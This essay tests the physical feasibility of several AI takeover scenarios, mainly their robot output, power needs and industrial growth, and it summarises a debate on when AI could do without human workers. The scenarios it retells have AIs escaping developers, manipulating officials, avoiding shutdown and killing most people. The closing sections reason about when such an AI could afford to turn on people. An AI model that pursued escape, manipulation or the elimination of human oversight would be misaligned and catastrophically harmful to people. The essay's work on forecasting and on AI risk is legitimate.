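Only one of the four stories, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is presented as a forecast. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes how an American company automates its own research and ends up with a superintelligence called Agent-5. The story has a hopeful ending and a "race" ending, which involves far more industry. In the race ending, Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government, and a successor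 called Consensus-1 replaces both Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard everything after 2026 as much less certain than what comes before, and they think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Clymer, describes an AI called U3 that escapes from its developer, starts a war and an epidemic, and then rebuilds industry with human recruits. Clymer calls the story "my worst nightmare", not a prediction, and expects real AI progress to be slower and easier to control.

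The third story comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are confident about how a race to superintelligence would end but not about the route, and the story illustrates one possibility. Its AI, Sable, works through people and companies for a long time before it has machines of its own.

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 story, presents a scenario called Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A still includes extremely fast growth, and Kokotajlo told Semafor in July 2026 that the group are "not exactly de-growthers".

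The table lists the main physical steps. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, often used as a unit of computing power.

| Story | Date | Physical step | What it needs | Nearest real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 | End of 2026 | AI draws up to 38 GW worldwide | Chips, power stations, grid connections | All data centres averaged 55 GW in 2025 |
| Agent-5 | Second half of 2028 | Special economic zones full of new industry | Converted car plants and new factories | 6 to 10 months to convert a plant |
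| Agent-5 | End of 2028 | A million new robots a month | For humanoids, 24 times today's supply of some gears | 16,000 humanoids in all of 2025 |
| Consensus-1 | Early 2030 | Robot industry fills large parts of the ocean | Floating factories and power plants | None |
| Consensus-1 | By 2035 | Trillions of tonnes of material in space | At least 110 years of today's world energy use per trillion tonnes, if lifted from the Earth | A few thousand tonnes launched a year |
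| U3 | Early 2026 | Hidden computers equal to 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Large planned AI sites average over 500 MW |
| U3 | By 2029 | Nuclear power plants under construction | Heavy industry and skilled builders | Usually five years or more per reactor |
| U3 | By 2031 | Robots outnumber human workers | Robot and chip factories | Humanoid output doubles every 6 months |
| Sable | No dates | Robots replace workers, then molecular machines replace robots | Robot factories, then an unknown technology | Nobody has built such molecular machines |
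| Plan A | 2032 | Up to 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in the US | Robot, chip and power plants | As above for humanoids |
| Plan A | 2033–2039 | US output grows about 80 percent a year | Almost complete automation | The fastest-growing countries took most of a decade to double |

The months Clymer gives for the war and the epidemic in 2026 contradict each other, so only his later dates are worth checking closely. His robot count is also already too low. In August 2026 in the story, people outnumber robots a million to one, which means about 8,000 robots, but manufacturers made twice that many humanoids in 2025 alone.

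### A million robots a month

The robot output in *AI 2027* is the easiest step to check because it has both a number and a date. A million a month is 12 million a year:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 times the 2025 output of humanoids

log₂ 750 = 9.55 doublings

36 months ÷ 9.55 = 3.8 months per doubling

Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months. At that pace, 9.55 doublings take 57 months, so production would reach a million a month in the second half of 2030, nearly two years later than in the story.

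The average understates the peak growth required, because the story's industrial build-up starts only around the middle of 2028. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubling every nine months by then. At that rate, it would reach about 320,000 a year by mid-2028. Getting from there to 12 million in six months takes 5.2 doublings, or one every five weeks. The fastest-growing wartime industry in their study, American synthetic rubber, took about five months to double.

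Denain and Rivière give a plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year for the end of 2030. The story's figure is slightly above that range and two years earlier.

However, the two timelines rest on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots. In the story, a superintelligence designs the robots, plans the factories and instructs each worker through a phone or augmented-reality glasses. Both governments waive their usual rules inside the zones, and investors provide trillions of dollars.

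The story also relies on converting existing factories, and there are enough of them. A humanoid plant needs about as much floor per robot as a car plant needs per car. Todd puts world car production at about 90 million a year, so building 12 million robots a year would take up roughly a seventh of the world's car factories. But conversion usually takes 6 to 10 months, so a project that started in mid-2028 would finish at the end of the year at the earliest. Gears are a tighter limit. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, so building 12 million a year would require 72 million reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year.

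It is also unclear what counts as a robot. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention "a variety of robots" without saying how many of each. In 2025 the world made nearly 50 million robots, or over 4 million a month, counting vacuum cleaners and drones. The milestone is hard to reach only if most of the million are machines that can do general physical work. A superintelligence might choose wheeled machines with simple grippers, which need fewer precision gears than humanoids.

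Better designs and management could therefore close part of the gap. They would help least with the five-week doublings of late 2028, because manufacturers must build more gear-cutting machines before they can cut more gears. A million advanced robots a month by the end of 2028 looks too early even with excellent management, though that rate is reasonable for a few years later. A commenter on Todd's article expects far more, guessing that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 200,000 a year, production would have to double every month.

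### From robot zones to the ocean

*AI 2027* assumes that the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy. The one-year figure agrees with estimates by Forethought and Binder for a fully automated economy. This agreement isn't independent support, though, because Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought for a treatment they "basically agree with".

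Trade does give a small robot zone an early advantage. In Binder's model, a whole economy starts slowly because it first has to build up its machine and metal industries. A small zone can instead buy steel, motors and electricity from the surrounding economy and put nearly all its own effort into expansion. This advantage shrinks as the zone grows, and it is gone once the zone is as large as the economy around it.

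The later steps need much faster growth. Suppose the zones cover 10,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028, about the area of Lebanon. If they doubled every year, they would cover a little over 22,000 square kilometres by early 2030. To cover even one percent of the ocean in those 14 months, they would have to double every seven weeks, because one percent is 3.6 million square kilometres, 360 times the starting area.

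Kokotajlo and colleagues do mention that robot industries might eventually grow faster, doubling in weeks as some insects do, or resembling an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the ocean in two months. Travel would limit how fast such an alga could spread, as with grey goo, unless it started in many places at once. But they also write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times. Today's world economy doubles about every 20 years, so at that rate it would double every eight months. That is too slow to fill large parts of the ocean by 2030, unless the machines there are spread very thinly.

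### Later dates for superintelligence

The forecasters have since moved their dates. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), which happens in August 2027 in the 2027 story. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in that story, but in 2030 in the Plan A scenario if governments do nothing.

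The timeline for building robots is more plausible if superintelligence arrives later, because robot production keeps growing in the meantime. If humanoid output is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every nine months, it reaches 3.2 million a year at the end of 2030, though makers of reducers would have to expand slightly more than they now plan. Reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2031 would then require output to grow 3.75 times in one year. In the Second World War, American tank production grew faster than that and fighter production somewhat more slowly. So the same robot milestone that looks out of reach for 2028 would require growth within the range of past emergencies if superintelligence arrived in 2030.

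### Control before factories

Factory limits matter less to these stories than the robot numbers suggest. In *AI 2027*, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, a year before robot production reaches a million a month. Agent-5 has no army at that point, but it gives officials useful advice, does them favours and makes itself hard to do without. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Sable also depends on people for most of its story. The survivors of a pandemic need Sable for medical treatment and robots to replace lost workers, so they help build the industry that later replaces them.

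If the robot factories in *AI 2027* were two years late, Consensus-1 might kill people in 2032 instead of 2030, but people would have lost control on the same date. The delay could still save them, because the AI would depend on people for two more years. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down, and they would have longer to notice something wrong and do so.

Working through institutions also takes time. Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that humans "only thinking at 1x speed" limit how fast society changes, although AI advisers would speed it up somewhat. In the 2027 story, military procurement is slow in 2026 and drug approval is still slow in 2028. Yet the committee that oversees Agent-5 grants it wide autonomy within weeks, as officials in a race with China might well do. Real governments have agreed on some emergency measures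 within days, but had usually prepared them years before.

Human workers could also take the place of many early robots. Forethought thinks AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". The zones of 2028 use the same method but have only months to show results.

Clymer's story needs even less industry at first. U3's hidden computers would use about as much electricity as a small town, and the human staff who stock its bases mostly buy ordinary equipment. The epidemic's speed is also plausible, since an infection that doubles every three days could reach a billion people in about ten weeks. But the death toll has no precedent, and the recovery is the least plausible part of the timeline. By January 2027 only 3 percent of people, or about 240 million, are alive. Many are starving in small groups, and the companies that supplied factories with parts no longer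 exist. One reader commented that so few people could not keep the necessary industry going.

U3's robots nevertheless outnumber its human workers by 2031. That is easy if U3 employs a hundred thousand people. If it employs a tenth of the survivors, it needs more than 24 million robots, which is at least two and a half years of output at the rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible for an intact world economy in 2030. U3 would first have to rebuild gear, motor and chip production.

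### Growth during a slowdown

Plan A slows the development of smarter AI but lets industry expand quickly under supervision. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, calls it a "wish list" in his 2026 post *Introducing Plan A* and describes double- and even triple-digit yearly growth. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors from each country can monitor.

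According to Rodriguez and Cox, nations in the scenario cap their growth at one doubling a year. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, reports that US output grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. The reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60 percent a year under the weaker restrictions that governments would probably adopt, or a doubling every one and a half to two and a half years. Both rates would be far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

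The cap on robots is just as loose by today's standards. Under it, total production can quadruple each year, doubling every six months as humanoids have recently done. The US limit for 2032 is 80 million robots, 5,000 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. Reaching it in seven years would take a doubling about every seven months. In the scenario, the cap does restrain growth, and companies pay around $200,000 for a permit to own one robot. The reviewer expects a higher price and disputes over what counts as a robot.

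The chips allowed under the limit would need more power than the robots. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5 billion of them would draw up to 3.5 terawatts, over two and a half times the 1.34 terawatts of US generating capacity given in *AI 2027*. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but even with a tenfold improvement, they would need 350 gigawatts before cooling. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centres together would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 114 gigawatts. Of the steps in Plan A up to 2032, reaching the chip limit looks the furthest ahead of current construction.

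This kind of slowdown is risky because, if the agreement collapsed after several years, developers would have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when it began and could race much faster. Under Plan A, countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal if it failed. The reviewer also sees the robot cap as a way to stop anyone from quickly rebuilding chip factories, but doubts that it is needed at the start. Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

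### When AI could do without people

An AI that wanted to get rid of people would first have to be able to manage without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when that could happen. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems with the mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers. If every person died, such systems could repair whatever broke and go on making chips. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

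Much of the disagreement is about whether today's robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks the limit is mainly software, as with self-driving cars, so better AI would make existing robots far more useful. Clymer assumes the same in his story. Lee doubts that current robots could do human work even with perfect software. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own small injuries.

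Lee emphasizes repair even more. If 10 million humanoids each wore out one joint motor a week, they would need 520 million replacements a year, enough for 13 to 26 million new robots with 20 to 40 joints each. Nearly all the motor industry's output would go into upkeep. If each robot had 30 joints and the motors lasted ten years on average, the same robots would need only 30 million replacements a year. Durability can therefore affect growth as much as factory capacity does.

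He points to machines that worked well but still spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he thought Starship's small delivery robots were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not widespread, perhaps because they need too much human help for the small profit they earn. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can and 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. Delivery robots are a weak test of demand, however, because robots that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money. At the 5 to 10 million robots a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, production would total 100 million within 10 to 20 years even if annual output stopped growing.

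Know-how is another difficulty. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work beforehand because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit, because chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and keep people mainly for unexpected faults.

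The number of people needed to keep AI running may matter more than the date when none are needed. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Lee accepts that an AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra suggests that, with millions of robots, a thousand or a few thousand people might then be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the last 1 percent of the work is spread across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces worldwide, and someone has to be near each site.

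A rough calculation supports Lee if AI needs most of the present economy. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, and 1 percent of their work would still occupy 35 million people. But an AI population wouldn't need restaurants, schools or most farms, and it could redesign the rest to need fewer awkward repairs. Cotra sees another path, in which superintelligent AI develops small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so it never needs a large humanoid workforce. Lee thinks this path might take decades.

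Both would change their minds if the number, cost and durability of humanoids improved much faster or slower than they expect. The six-month doubling so far is only weak evidence for Cotra, because few of those robots do useful work yet. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count how many people it needs each year.

### Damaging the infrastructure it runs on

Until AI is self-sufficient, an AI that destroyed the economy would also cut off its own supplies. It would lose power first. Data centres usually have diesel for a few days at most, and a grid without operators, repair crews or fuel deliveries would not last much longer. Its chips would last much longer. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years.

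Such an AI could therefore survive much more easily than it could grow. A computer cluster the size of U3's could run on about a square kilometre of solar panels and large batteries, with a small crew of people or robots to replace pumps and clean the panels. The AI could last for years in a ruined world without being able to make advanced chips. To expand again, it would need the thousands of suppliers behind a chip factory, and it might have killed the people who knew how to run them.

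A patient AI therefore has a reason to protect the grid and keep people working until it can replace them. In the 2027 story, Consensus-1 waits until robots run most of the economy. U3 attacks much earlier, but it stockpiles equipment, keeps its human allies alive and accepts years of rebuilding. People also have some power over an AI that needs them, since they can refuse to work or switch it off. Cotra points out that this protection weakens well before AI is fully self-sufficient. An AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing to help or could be forced to.

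Dependence on people would do little to stop an AI that misjudged how much it needed them, or one that pursued a narrow task without caring whether it survived. It also would not deter people from using AI for sabotage, because they would not need the AI to keep running afterwards.
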